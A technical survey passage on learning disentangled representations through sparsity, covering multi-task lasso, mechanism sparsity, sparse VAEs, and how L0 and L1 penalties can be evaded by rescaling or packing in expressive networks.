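A normalisation layer fixes the scale of the coordinates, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by enlarging the coordinates and shrinking their weights. When a task has several classes, the penalty groups all the weights on a coordinate, so the predictor drops the coordinate for every class at once. Lachapelle and colleagues also tried moving the penalty to the outer problem, which is easier to optimise, and got very similar results.

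### The test on 3D Shapes

The scenes in 3D Shapes have six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Lachapelle and colleagues generated new tasks throughout training, each with 50 labelled images. Every factor had an even chance of entering a task's rule, with a random weight drawn from a bell curve. They compared three methods:

- inner Lasso, the method just described;
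- inner Ridge, which replaces the L1 penalty with a squared one;
- inner Ridge followed by linear ICA, to undo the remaining matrix.

The experiments varied the correlation between the factors from 0 to 0.99 and also added noise to the factors, which otherwise take a few evenly spaced values. These are the mean correlation coefficients reported for individual models.

| Correlation between factors | Method | MCC |
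|---|---|---|
| 0 | inner Lasso, best penalty | 0.99 |
| 0 | no penalty | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | inner Lasso, best penalty | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | inner Ridge, best penalty | 0.79 |

Strong correlations between the factors and noise on them badly hurt Ridge with ICA, while Inner Lasso was robust to both. The harm from correlations was expected, because ICA assumes that the factors are independent.

Correlated factors inflate the MCC, so the 0.96 is less impressive than it looks. Six copies of the factors' average would score about the same here. Two other checks are more convincing. When Lachapelle and colleagues changed one factor of an image at a time, mostly one coordinate responded, though less cleanly than in the model trained on uncorrelated factors. The DCI scores, which they computed from regression weights instead of correlations, also favoured inner Lasso when the factors were correlated.

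All three methods recovered the factors up to a linear transformation, except when the penalty was very large. This agrees with the proof, which shows that accurate prediction determines the factors up to a linear transformation and uses sparsity to remove the remaining ambiguity.

They then violated the condition on supports. When the tasks used only the factor pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, the MCC of inner Lasso fell but remained reasonably high. It may have failed to separate the factors within each pair, because two uncorrelated factors mixed at 45 degrees still score 0.71. When every task used all six factors, inner Lasso performed poorly and inner Ridge beat it.

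Another test violated the sparsity assumption more mildly. Every factor had a nonzero weight in every task, but the weights came from a distribution that makes many of them small and a few large. Inner Lasso disentangled the factors about as well as before, so the method may not need strictly sparse tasks, as long as a few factors dominate each one.

### The few-shot test on photographs

Lachapelle and colleagues also tried a version of the method on miniImageNet, a set of photographs used to test how well a model learns new categories from a few examples. Each task was to sort images into five categories, given five labelled examples of each. The encoder produced about 16,000 features. The predictors were support-vector machines, which are fitted to leave a wide margin between classes, with the grouped L1 penalty added. During training, they measured each predictor's error on images not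 used to fit it, so Theorem 3.1 does not directly cover this version.

The penalty need not reduce accuracy on real images, since accuracy on new tasks matched the unpenalised version's up to a sparsity level of about 30%, then began to fall. If the sparsity level is the share of features with zero weight, a typical predictor at 30% still used around 11,000 features, far too many for a person to read. Some features served many tasks and others few, with a gradual decline between them, so the tasks did share features. But nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, so the experiment can't show that single features match single factors.

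### What the builder has to supply

The most obvious difficulty is getting labels for many tasks. On 3D Shapes, a program that knew the true factors could generate unlimited tasks. With real data, one way to get many tasks is to reuse one set of class labels. *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) does this by repeatedly drawing a random subset of the classes and making the choice between them a task. This requires no new labels, but it gives the builder little control over which factors the tasks need. For example, if cats and dogs differ in many ways, telling them apart is not a sparse task.

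The builder also has to choose the penalty λ without knowing the true factors. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide because an entangled representation can predict just as well. Lachapelle and colleagues left the problem open and suggested a heuristic that ranks settings by how well repeated runs agree, but such agreement is only weak evidence. The scores in the table above therefore show what the method can achieve when someone who knows the true factors chooses λ.

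Third, the theorem requires the encoder to have exactly as many coordinates as there are factors. With spare coordinates, an encoder could store a factor such as position twice and let half the tasks use each copy, and every task would still be sparse. Fumero and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty alone did not disentangle well when there were spare coordinates, and added a penalty that encourages tasks to share features. It takes each coordinate's share of the total weight over a batch of tasks and penalises the entropy of those shares. If position is the only factor in use, two equally used copies have an entropy of 0.69 nats and a single copy has none, so dropping the duplicate lowers the penalty.

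### Allowing nonlinear predictors

The theorem also requires each label to depend linearly on the factors. A label for whether an object is near the centre breaks this rule, because it is yes for middle positions and no on both sides. Fumero and colleagues prove a related result for nonlinear tasks, showing that the data determine each factor up to an invertible change of that coordinate. But their proof assumes that the factors are independent, and it does not provide a training method. They use linear predictors in practice and acknowledge that real data probably violate their assumptions.

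Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, replace the tasks with classes of images. Each class influences some of the latent concepts, and an L0 penalty keeps the number of links between classes and concepts small. Their condition for recovering a concept is nearly the same as the one on supports. Some group of classes must together influence every other concept but not this one. Their result doesn't require a linear rule or a particular form of mixing function, but the concepts must be independent within each class.

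Zheng and colleagues also prove which factors can still be separated when the condition fails. Suppose that the class "shark" involves the concepts predator, sleek body and ocean, while "turtle" involves ocean and shell. Comparing the two classes separates predator and sleek body from ocean and shell, but it can't separate predator from sleek body. A third class that involved only one of those two would help. This result is useful when tasks cover some factors better than others, since a few gaps do not ruin the whole representation. Their method reached higher MCCs on synthetic data that met the conditions than on data without the required structure. On photographs of clothes, single coordinates appeared to control sleeve length or heel height, but the evidence is visual.

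The theorem in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* has weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. It allows arbitrary nonlinear relations between factors and tasks, and shows that a sparsity penalty can separate the factors a task needs from those it doesn't, but it does not guarantee that the needed factors are separated from each other. For example, a driving system could learn to ignore the colour of other cars, but might still mix their position and speed in the same coordinates.

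Sparsity can also apply to the changes between predictors instead of the predictors themselves. *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations* (2024) arranges related environments in a tree and penalises the number of weights that differ between neighbours. As before, the proof first reduces the ambiguity to a matrix and then uses sparsity to remove that matrix. This version might be preferable when each prediction needs many factors but a change of environment affects only a few. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) removes the matrix without sparse predictors, by assuming that the distribution of tasks determines how the factors are distributed given the task.

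### Getting by with finitely many tasks

Later theorems need only finitely many tasks, but they apply to a different setting. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) study networks that receive noisy observations and answer several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary the true factors lie on. If the network outputs correct probabilities, each one shows how far the factors are from a boundary. With at least as many independent boundaries as factors, these distances determine the network's best estimate of every factor. The method needs noise because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side the factors are on.

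Vafidis and colleagues use "disentangled" to mean that the factors lie along roughly perpendicular directions, which need not line up with individual coordinates. A rotation would not change the angles between these directions, so for a sparse model their theorem replaces only the first half of the argument.

In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) recover categorical factors, such as shape or colour, down to single units. Their encoder ends in several blocks of units, and in each block only the unit with the largest input is active. Rotating this code would produce fractional values, which the blocks can't represent. If the network solves the tasks perfectly and the tasks are varied enough, each block must represent one factor, though the order of the blocks and of the units within them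 is arbitrary. The theorem requires at least as many tasks as there are categories across all factors, but it doesn't require sparse predictors.

In a test with five factors of five categories each, three of five runs solved all 30 tasks perfectly, and those three recovered every factor. Twenty tasks were enough in some runs, but no run reached perfect accuracy with fewer. A builder can therefore recognise a good run here by its task accuracy, which is impossible with the inner Lasso. But the guarantee assumes that the blocks match the true factors in number and size, and Gutheil and colleagues warn that larger blocks let the network store factors in a partly entangled way.

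An experiment on a version of dSprites with coloured shapes used 50 tasks and added an L1 penalty to the predictors, because early experiments without it had given weaker results. Three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the others recovered 26 and 28. In a separate test on synthetic data, a new classifier trained on 100 examples of the learned code did better than one trained on 4,400 examples of the raw input (an area under the ROC curve of 0.993 against 0.973). This comparison does not count the 10,000 training inputs, labelled for 50 other tasks, that were used to learn the code.

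## Learning factors from sparse actions, dynamics and decoders

Sparse multi-task learning uses labels for hundreds of tasks, which take work to collect. Data often already include other records that can replace these labels, such as a robot's commands, the order of a video's frames, or the named columns of a spreadsheet. Commands can do this if each one changes only a few factors, frame order if each factor affects only a few others a moment later, and columns if each one depends on only a few factors.

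### Sparse actions and sparse dynamics

In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) use the first two kinds of sparsity, which they call mechanism sparsity. Their model has three parts.

- At each time t, the mixing function turns the current factors into an observation, plus some noise.
- Given everything that happened before t, the factors at time t are independent of each other.
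- A graph has an arrow from an action or a past factor to each present factor that it affects.

The second part rules out effects within a single time step. In the extended version of the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues defend this assumption for fast recordings, since no cause acts faster than light. But at one frame per second, a robot could hit a ball between two frames, and the new positions of the robot and the ball would depend on each other in a way the model can't represent.

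Independence given the past is not enough to determine the factors. Suppose that two factors follow the rules

z₁ (new) = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + a + noise

z₂ (new) = 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise

where a is an action and the noise is Gaussian with equal variance for both factors. In the coordinates turned by 45 degrees, u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, the rules become

u₁ (new) = 0.2u₁ + 0.71a + noise

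u₂ (new) = 0.8u₂ + 0.71a + noise

The noise terms are still independent, so both models fit the data equally well. The true model has five arrows, with four between the factors and one from the action. The rotated model has four, so penalizing the total number of arrows would select the wrong model. Penalizing only the action's arrows would select the right one, because the action affects one true factor but both rotated ones.

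The theorems exclude such cases by requiring sufficient influence. For arrows between factors, this means roughly that the strengths of the effects must vary enough from one state to another, whereas in this case they are always the same four numbers. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic dynamics are complex enough to meet the requirement.

To see how sparsity then helps, let v be the map from the learned coordinates to the true factors. Two models that fit equally well must assign the same log density to the next observation, after a correction for how much v stretches space. The correction doesn't depend on the action, so it disappears when we ask how the action changes the slope of the log density. This leaves

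learned effects = (slopes of v)ᵀ × true effects

Each table of effects has a row for every factor and a column for every action, with a zero wherever the graph has no arrow. If v mixes factors, the multiplication usually spreads one nonzero entry over several rows. Requiring the learned table to have no more nonzero entries than the true one therefore limits how v can mix the factors.

### Which factors stay mixed

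The first version of the theory covered only graphs that separate every factor. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, extended it to any graph by working out which factors can stay mixed. A true factor i can depend on the learned coordinate for another factor j only if j has all of i's links. That is, every action and past factor that affects i must also affect j, and j must affect every later factor that i affects.

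In the scene with the tree, the robot and the ball, the factors are the three horizontal positions. The robot can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off either of them.

| Factor | Past factors that affect it | Later factors it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | tree | tree, robot, ball |
| Robot | tree, robot | robot, ball |
| Ball | tree, robot, ball | ball |

For every pair of factors, each has a link that the other lacks. The robot, for example, affects both itself and the ball, while the ball affects itself but not the robot. So the robot has an outgoing link to its own future that the ball lacks, and the ball has an incoming link from its own past that the robot lacks. This is the graphical criterion for complete disentanglement, and the scene meets it without any recorded actions. Any graph meets it if every factor affects its own future and no two factors have links in both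 directions.

Now suppose the robot is programmed to follow the ball. The ball's past position then affects the robot, and the two have identical links. The theorem still separates the tree, but the robot and the ball can stay mixed in two coordinates, which is called partial disentanglement. A log of the robot's wheel commands would help, because the commands affect the robot but not the ball. The robot's position would then get its own coordinate, although the ball's position might still depend on both coordinates.

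Sometimes the remaining mixture is harmless. The horizontal and vertical positions of one object often have the same links, so the data may not determine which directions to use as axes. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien note that the method can typically still separate that object's position from the other objects. A sparse predictor for a question about that object would then need two coordinates instead of one, but it could ignore the rest of the scene.

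When only actions are used, the rule is the condition on task supports from multi-task learning, with actions in place of tasks. If the wheel command is the only information in the scene, the guarantee covers only the robot. Nothing distinguishes the tree from the ball, because no action affects either of them.

### Experiments with unknown targets

An "action" can also be the number that identifies an experiment. For example, a biologist might switch off one gene in each batch of cells and record which gene it was, without knowing which underlying processes the change affects. Lachapelle and colleagues treat this as an intervention with unknown targets. The model learns during training which factors each experiment changes, represented by arrows from the experiment to those factors. The assumption that there are few arrows is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues.

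Sparse interventions can identify factors when general changes in the data cannot. In the earlier example of two Gaussian factors recorded in the morning and the evening, a change in the averages alone could not rule out a rotation. If one experiment shifts only the first factor's average, a model with rotated factors needs two arrows to explain the shift, so a limit of one arrow rules that model out.

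Sparsity can also reduce the number of conditions needed. Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem requires 21 conditions for ten factors whose means and variances change. Lachapelle and colleagues give a case where ten interventions, each on a different factor, and one baseline are enough.

Many methods that allow factors to affect each other instantaneously require every intervention to target a single factor. Mechanism sparsity allows several targets per intervention but no instantaneous effects. When cells are measured only once, it therefore requires the factors to be independent within each experiment, which is a strong assumption about biology.

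### Training with a limit on arrows

The method trains a variational autoencoder together with a network that predicts each factor from its past. Each possible input to each factor's prediction has a switch that controls whether the network can use it. During training the switches are random, and the model learns the probability that each one is on. The expected number of switches that are on varies smoothly with these probabilities, so training can reduce it in small steps.

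The 2021 version penalized each arrow, while the later versions limit the expected number of arrows to β. A limit of 20 arrows is easier to interpret than a penalty of 0.01 per arrow. Training starts with every arrow allowed and lowers the limit steadily over the first 150,000 of 300,000 steps, because removing arrows too early would leave the other parameters too little time to adjust.

The right limit on the number of arrows is the true number, which a user doesn't know. Lachapelle and colleagues choose a limit by checking how well repeated runs agree, after excluding graphs with fewer arrows than factors. In their main experiments, this gave a reasonable limit, though not always the best one.

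They tested the method on simulated data with ten factors, which a random neural network mixed into the observations. In one dataset, the actions changed the factors, whose variances were not constant. When they limited the graph to the true number of arrows, the MCC was 0.98. It was 0.70 without the limit and 0.59 for the identifiable VAE of Khemakhem and colleagues, which also uses the actions. Linear combinations of the coordinates predicted the true factors with an average correlation of at least 0.94 in all three cases, so the two weaker models captured the information about the factors but mixed it across coordinates.

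The next table shows what happened when they drew the arrows from ten actions at random. The last column gives the share of possible arrows that the limited model got wrong.

| Chance of each arrow | MCC without a limit | MCC with the true limit | Wrong arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 21% |

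A sparser graph does not always make the factors easier to tell apart. When each possible arrow from an action to a factor had a 10% chance of being present, the model found the graph perfectly, but about a third of the factors had no arrow from any action, so nothing separated them. At 90%, the actions affected nearly every factor and were no more useful for telling them apart. On average, the rule about shared links permits about 35 of the 90 possible mixings at either extreme, but only about 6 at 40% or 60%.

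When the information came from time instead of actions, the limit raised the MCC from 0.66 to 1.00 for graphs with 10% of the possible arrows between different factors. For graphs with 40%, it raised the MCC only from 0.61 to 0.82, although the theory predicted nearly complete separation in both cases. The denser graphs were harder to learn, with 27% of the arrows wrong.

Violating the sufficient influence condition also reduced the benefit. With actions, the limit still raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86, but with time it gave no improvement.

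For graphs that allow only partial disentanglement, the MCC is misleading because even a perfect result can't reach 1. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also score how well each true factor can be predicted from only the coordinates the theory allows it to depend on. This score was nearly perfect at some limit on all four datasets built for the purpose, while the MCC never came close to 1. So the learned models mixed the factors in about the way the theory predicts.

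### When the links change from moment to moment

A fixed graph has an arrow wherever one thing can ever affect another. In billiards, any ball can hit any other, so the fixed graph connects every pair of balls, even though most balls aren't touching at any given moment.

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this momentary sparsity to recover the parameters of physical systems, such as masses and damping coefficients. Each parameter stays constant within a recorded trajectory but differs between trajectories. With a fixed graph, the method can identify a parameter if no other parameter affects all the parts of the system that it affects. If the graph changes with the state, another parameter prevents identification only if, in every state, it affects all the parts that the first parameter affects.

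Suppose ball 1 collides with ball 2 in one part of a recording and with ball 3 in another. In the first collision, the masses of balls 1 and 2 affect the same two velocities, so the model can't separate them from this collision alone. The same is true of the masses of balls 1 and 3 in the second collision. But the model has to use the same representation throughout the recording. The first collision allows the coordinate for mass 1 to mix only with mass 2, and the second allows it to mix only with mass 3, so it can't mix with either.

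Their decoder is a transformer called SPARTAN, which switches its attention links on and off depending on the current state. Training minimises the number of paths through these links while keeping the other losses, mainly the prediction error, below a chosen target. The user has to choose this target but doesn't have to guess the number of arrows. The model first learns to predict with an entangled representation, then has to reorganise it as the links disappear. Very large attention scores can block this reorganisation, so training also penalises them.

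Baumgartner and colleagues compared four decoders on four simulated systems, with eight random seeds each. In the two systems where a fixed graph is enough, both SPARTAN and a model with a fixed sparse graph consistently reached an MCC close to 1. Only SPARTAN recovered the parameters consistently in both of the other systems. An ordinary transformer also did well on colliding balls, perhaps because attention already tends to use only a few links at a time. All the decoders had similar prediction errors, so comparing those errors would not have revealed which decoder had separated the parameters.

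The separated parameters were also easier to interpret. In a system with two particles, changing one learned parameter weakened the spring on the blue particle without affecting the red one. But the method took the particles' states as input, not images of them, and it required the number of parameters in advance.

### Sparse decoders and anchor features

Tables often have neither actions nor a time order, but the sparse decoder of Moran and colleagues, called the sparse VAE, can use their columns instead. With wⱼ as the list of factor weights for column j, it computes

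xⱼ = output j of the decoder applied to (wⱼ × z) + noise

where the multiplication is entry by entry. The zeros remove factors before they enter the decoder, so the decoder can still be nonlinear.

The lasso shrinks large weights, so Moran and colleagues use a spike-and-slab lasso instead. This prior combines a narrow distribution around zero, the spike, with a broad one, the slab. Training strongly shrinks weights that probably belong to the spike and barely shrinks those that probably belong to the slab. The prior can also remove whole factors. In a simulation with two true factors, a model that started with five ended with all the weights on three of them at zero.

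The guarantee depends on anchor features, which are columns that depend on only one factor. Each factor needs at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function. The anchors don't have to be known in advance because they can be identified from the covariances. Suppose two factors have variance 1 and covariance 0.6, and each has two anchors that equal the factor plus independent noise. Two anchors of the same factor then have a covariance of 1, while anchors of different factors have a covariance of 0.6, so the pairs with the larger covariance are the ones that share a factor. Once the anchors are known, each factor is determined up to an invertible transformation of that factor alone.

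The factors may be correlated, but not perfectly. Moran and colleagues imagine a collection of news articles in which sports and politics always appear together. An anchor word for sports would then be as strongly correlated with a word for politics as with another word for sports, so the data would not be enough to separate the two topics.

Real columns will rarely meet the requirement that anchors share exactly the same function. Even the simulation violates it, since one column is the first factor and another is twice that factor. The sparse VAE still recovered the factors, so the requirement may be stronger than the method needs in practice. The sparse VAE also outperformed an ordinary VAE at every correlation tested, although its scores declined once the correlation exceeded 0.4.

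Moran and colleagues measured how well each model predicted held-out entries in real data. The first two rows below show the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The last row shows how accurately a simple classifier identified mouse brain cell types from the learned factors. Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older linear method.

| Data | Sparse VAE | Ordinary VAE | Matrix factorisation |
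|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 170.9 | 175.9 | 198.6 |
| Words in paper abstracts | 245.0 | 252.6 | 267.2 |
| Gene activity (accuracy) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Sparsity did not reduce accuracy here, but the sparse VAE's advantage over an ordinary VAE was small, especially for the cells. The sparse VAE also predicted better when the correlations between topics changed between training and testing. For the largest change, it scored 52.4 against the ordinary VAE's 54.6, where lower is better. This fits the idea that predictions for a word tied to one topic are less likely to rely on information from another.

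The factors were fairly easy to name. One had "policy", "planning" and "heuristic" among its top words, which suggests reinforcement learning. But matrix factorisation also found readable topics, so readable word lists are not evidence that the sparse VAE found the true factors.

The method suits genes better than pixels because it needs fixed columns. A gene may take part in only a few biological processes, and the same list of weights can describe them for every cell. Across a set of photographs, a pixel can depend on the position and colour of every object, so its list of weights would have few zeros.

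Computation is another limit, because each column needs its own pass through the decoder. A training step with 500 words takes 500 passes, compared with one for an ordinary VAE.

### When the noise is not independent

The sparse VAE assumes that the columns are independent once the factors are known. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, give a medical case where this kind of assumption fails. The factor of interest is the state of a patient's lung cancer, and the observation is a chest X-ray. How deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease, and it changes many regions of the image at once, so those regions remain correlated even among patients in the same disease state.

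Their theory divides the observation into three blocks. If the blocks were independent given the factors, the distribution of the data would determine a set of eigenvalues, each equal to the probability that one block has a certain appearance given the factors. For example, if a region is dark in 20% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.7. Dependent noise shifts the eigenvalues, but we can still tell which is which if each shifts by less than 0.25, half the gap between them. The factors are then determined as a group, separately from the noise.

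Separating the factors from each other requires two more assumptions. First, the factors must be independent, or independent given a known variable such as the hospital. Second, for each factor, there must be a set of observed features that have only that factor in common, which is again a sparsity condition on the links.

Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error when the noise is too strong for exact recovery. The bound grows in proportion to the noise and is smaller when different factor values produce clearly different data. But it covers only the factors as a group, so it doesn't guarantee that a sparse predictor could use one coordinate per factor. It also depends on how the unobserved factors generate the data, which a user can't measure directly.

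In simulations, the method had the highest MCC when the conditions for exact recovery held, and it predicted the true factors best when those conditions failed. Removing either the model of dependent noise or the sparsity penalty lowered both scores. The theory therefore holds even when the noise is not independent, but separating individual factors still requires sparse links.

### Matching the data to a method

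The choice of method depends mainly on what data is available and which kind of sparsity is plausible for it. The last column lists signs of trouble that a user can check for without knowing the true factors.

| Available data | What should be sparse | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions or numbered experiments | The factors that each action changes | Several coordinates respond to the same actions |
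| Ordered frames | The effects of past factors on present ones | Prediction errors for different factors are correlated within a frame |
| Trajectories of systems with different parameters | The parameters that matter at each moment | Two parameters are always active together |
| Columns with fixed meanings | The factors behind each column | A factor has no column to itself |

The learned graph is a useful first check. If two coordinates have the same links, a builder should treat them as a group, even if each seems to have a clear meaning. New data can sometimes separate them. For the robot that follows the ball, a few recordings of someone moving only the ball would help more than many more hours of the same behaviour.

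The builder can also test whether the true graph is sparse by gradually lowering the limit on arrows. If the influences vary enough, a model needs at least as many arrows as the true graph to fit perfectly, so the fit to new data should stay level until the limit falls below the true number, then get worse. If it gets worse immediately, the true graph is probably dense, and sparsity will not separate the factors. A long level stretch is encouraging but not conclusive, because the rotated model at the start of this section fits perfectly with fewer arrows than the true model.

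Correlated prediction errors within a frame suggest that the factors affect each other faster than the camera records. A higher frame rate may fix this. In a table, correlations that remain between columns after accounting for the factors suggest either dependent noise or a missing factor. Adding a factor is easier to try first. If the new factor has weights on nearly every column, as breathing depth would in the X-rays, it probably describes a shared disturbance, which would mean the noise was not independent as assumed.

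## Making sparsity hold in an expressive network

An expressive network, one that can represent nearly any function of its input, can often satisfy a penalty or limit on the number of factors without becoming simpler. It can change the scale on which it stores a factor, or store two factors in one number. Even when the sparsity is real, many units may stop working during training. Each of these problems has remedies, but some remedies make another problem worse.

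### L0 has no useful gradient

The L0 count stays the same while a weight changes and jumps only at zero, so its slope gives training nothing to follow.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, get around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate, much like the switches on the arrows in mechanism sparsity. In the simplest version the gate is either 0 or 1, and training learns the probability π that it is 1. Suppose every nonzero weight costs 0.1, and the model's error is 0.2 with the factor and 0.5 without it. The expected cost is then

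0.2π + 0.5(1 − π) + 0.1π = 0.5 − 0.2π

The expected loss falls as π rises, so training keeps the factor. If the penalty per weight were 0.4, the expected loss would be 0.5 + 0.1π, and training would push π towards zero.

A hundred gates have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so training has to sample them. But a sampled 0 or 1 passes no slope back to π. The usual workarounds give noisy or biased slopes, or gates that never quite reach zero. Louizos and colleagues instead draw each gate from a continuous distribution that runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. With the settings in their illustration, about 23% of the gates are exactly 0, another 23% are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between, where they can pass a slope back. One gate can also cover a group of weights. In a sparse latent model, the natural group is every weight applied to a given latent unit, so that closing the gate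 removes the unit.

The gates don't shrink the weights they keep, but they can be hard to train. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares them on a toy language task with the cruder method of keeping only the largest weights. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every sparsity level. Under a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so the researchers had to cap the sparsity that the penalty rewarded.

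### L1 shrinks what it keeps

As in the lasso, the L1 penalty shrinks every entry it leaves nonzero by the same amount, so minimising ½(a − 1)² + 0.2|a| gives a = 0.8 instead of 1. A fixed penalty of 0.2 for each nonzero entry would leave a at 1, because the total loss is 0.2 there and 0.5 at a = 0.

Small entries lose proportionally more. An entry of 0.4 falls to 0.2. Multiplying everything by 1.25 would restore the 1 but raise the 0.2 only to 0.25, so a reader would still underrate the weaker factors.

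One remedy is to use L1 only to choose the support, then refit the remaining weights without a penalty. This takes a second round of fitting, and it can't bring back a factor that L1 wrongly removed.

Another is a spike-and-slab prior, which charges mainly for being active. Variational sparse coding puts such a prior on the code of a VAE. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs a probability γ that the coordinate is active, along with the usual mean and variance. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, give a formula for the loss in which each coordinate costs

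γ · ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) + γ log(γ/α) + (1 − γ) log((1 − γ)/(1 − α))

where α is the prior probability of being active. If α is 0.1, a coordinate that is certainly on costs 2.3 nats more than in an ordinary VAE, and one that is certainly off costs 0.1 nats. The μ² term still pulls large values towards zero, so some shrinkage remains.

This prior makes each code sparse, but it doesn't make similar inputs use the same coordinates. Two pictures of sneakers could activate different sets of coordinates, and a reader would learn little about sneakers from either. Sangari Abiz and colleagues penalize differences between the activation probabilities of examples in the same class. This penalty requires class labels, which variational sparse coding does not need.

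### Rescaling evades L1

A feature with the value 0.5 and a weight of 3 contributes 1.5 to the output. If the encoder multiplies the feature by 100 and the predictor divides the weight by 100, the contribution is still 1.5 (50 × 0.03), but the penalty on the weight falls from 3λ to 0.03λ. Enlarging the features a hundredfold has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, so a network that can enlarge them without limit can use every factor with almost no penalty.

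This trade is possible between any two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by 100 multiplies its output by 100. The trade also works in reverse if the penalty falls on the activations of a sparse autoencoder, where the activations can shrink by a factor of 100 while the decoder's weights grow by the same factor.

Normalisation prevents this. The multi-task method of Lachapelle and colleagues fixes the scale of the coordinates before it fits each lasso. In a sparse autoencoder, a builder can fix the length of each decoder direction. However, normalising coordinates magnifies the weak ones along with their noise. If a nearly constant coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, raising that to 1 multiplies its noise by 100.

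A builder can also penalise both a feature s and its weight w. The penalty ½(s² + w²) is 4.6 for the pair (0.5, 3) and 1,250 for the pair (50, 0.03). Both pairs have a product of 1.5, and no rescaling that keeps this product can bring the penalty below 1.5, which it reaches when both numbers are about 1.22. However, the pair then behaves like a single weight under L1, so the shrinkage returns.

L0 doesn't have this problem, since 0.03 is just as nonzero as 3.

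### Packing evades L0

Suppose two factors have the values 0.37 and 0.82, each known to two decimal places. One unit can store both of them as

0.37 + 0.82/100 = 0.3782

A later layer can multiply 0.3782 by 100 to get 37.82. The whole part gives the first factor and the decimal part gives the second. The L0 count is 1, but anything that uses the unit can depend on both factors.

A network can also encode information in which unit is active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) notes that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs perfectly with one active unit at a time if it had a unit for every possible input. It would be as sparse as possible but have no structure. For the 480,000 images of Shapes3D, 480,000 units would be enough.

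Continuity makes packing harder. As the stored number rises from 0.3799 to 0.3800, the second factor has to drop from 0.99 to 0, a slope of about −9,900. Over the whole range, the unpacking function is a sawtooth with a hundred teeth. A single ReLU layer can approximate it with about 200 units, so continuity is an obstacle only for a small network.

A continuous encoder can't map two continuous factors to a single number without giving some different pairs of values the same code. This limit doesn't apply to factors with a finite number of values, which most benchmarks use. Nineteen bits are enough to tell all the images in Shapes3D apart, and an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so one such number can hold a separate code for every image.

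Adding noise is a better way to stop a unit from storing two factors in one number. An error of 0.001 in the stored number changes the second factor by 0.1, and an error of 0.01 destroys it. More generally, if a unit's signal has variance S and its Gaussian noise has variance N, it can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, that is 3.3 bits, which is enough for one factor with ten levels but not for two. The drawback is that no factor can have more than about ten distinguishable levels.

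The defence fails if the network controls the noise. It can multiply the signal by 100 to make noise of a fixed size negligible, which is the rescaling trick again. A VAE sets its own noise level, with a penalty of roughly −log σ nats for each coordinate. Storing two factors separately with σ = 0.01 adds 4.6 nats each, or 9.2 in total. Packing them into one coordinate with σ = 0.0001 also adds 9.2, so the ordinary VAE penalty is the same for both.

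A spike-and-slab prior with α = 0.1 breaks the tie wrongly, in favor of packed storage. It adds 2.3 nats for each active coordinate and 0.1 for each inactive one, so the penalty is 13.8 nats for separate storage and 11.6 for packed storage. A stronger preference for few active units increases the advantage of packing.

Restricting the predictor to linear functions also helps. If both factors are independent and evenly spread, the packed number has a correlation of only 0.01 with the second factor, so a linear predictor can't use it to recover that factor. This is one reason to accept linear predictors in multi-task learning, even though they can't express a rule such as "near the centre". Allowing each unit only a few values also limits packing, but ten values are still enough to pack two factors with three levels each.

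### Setting the number of active units

A constraint sets the sparsity directly, so the builder doesn't have to search for the penalty weight λ that produces it. Training then finds the best model at that sparsity. The TopK activation does this by keeping the k largest units for each input and setting the others to zero. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for sparse autoencoders, keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The table shows what happens to three units with values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15.

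| Method | 1.0 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.15 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

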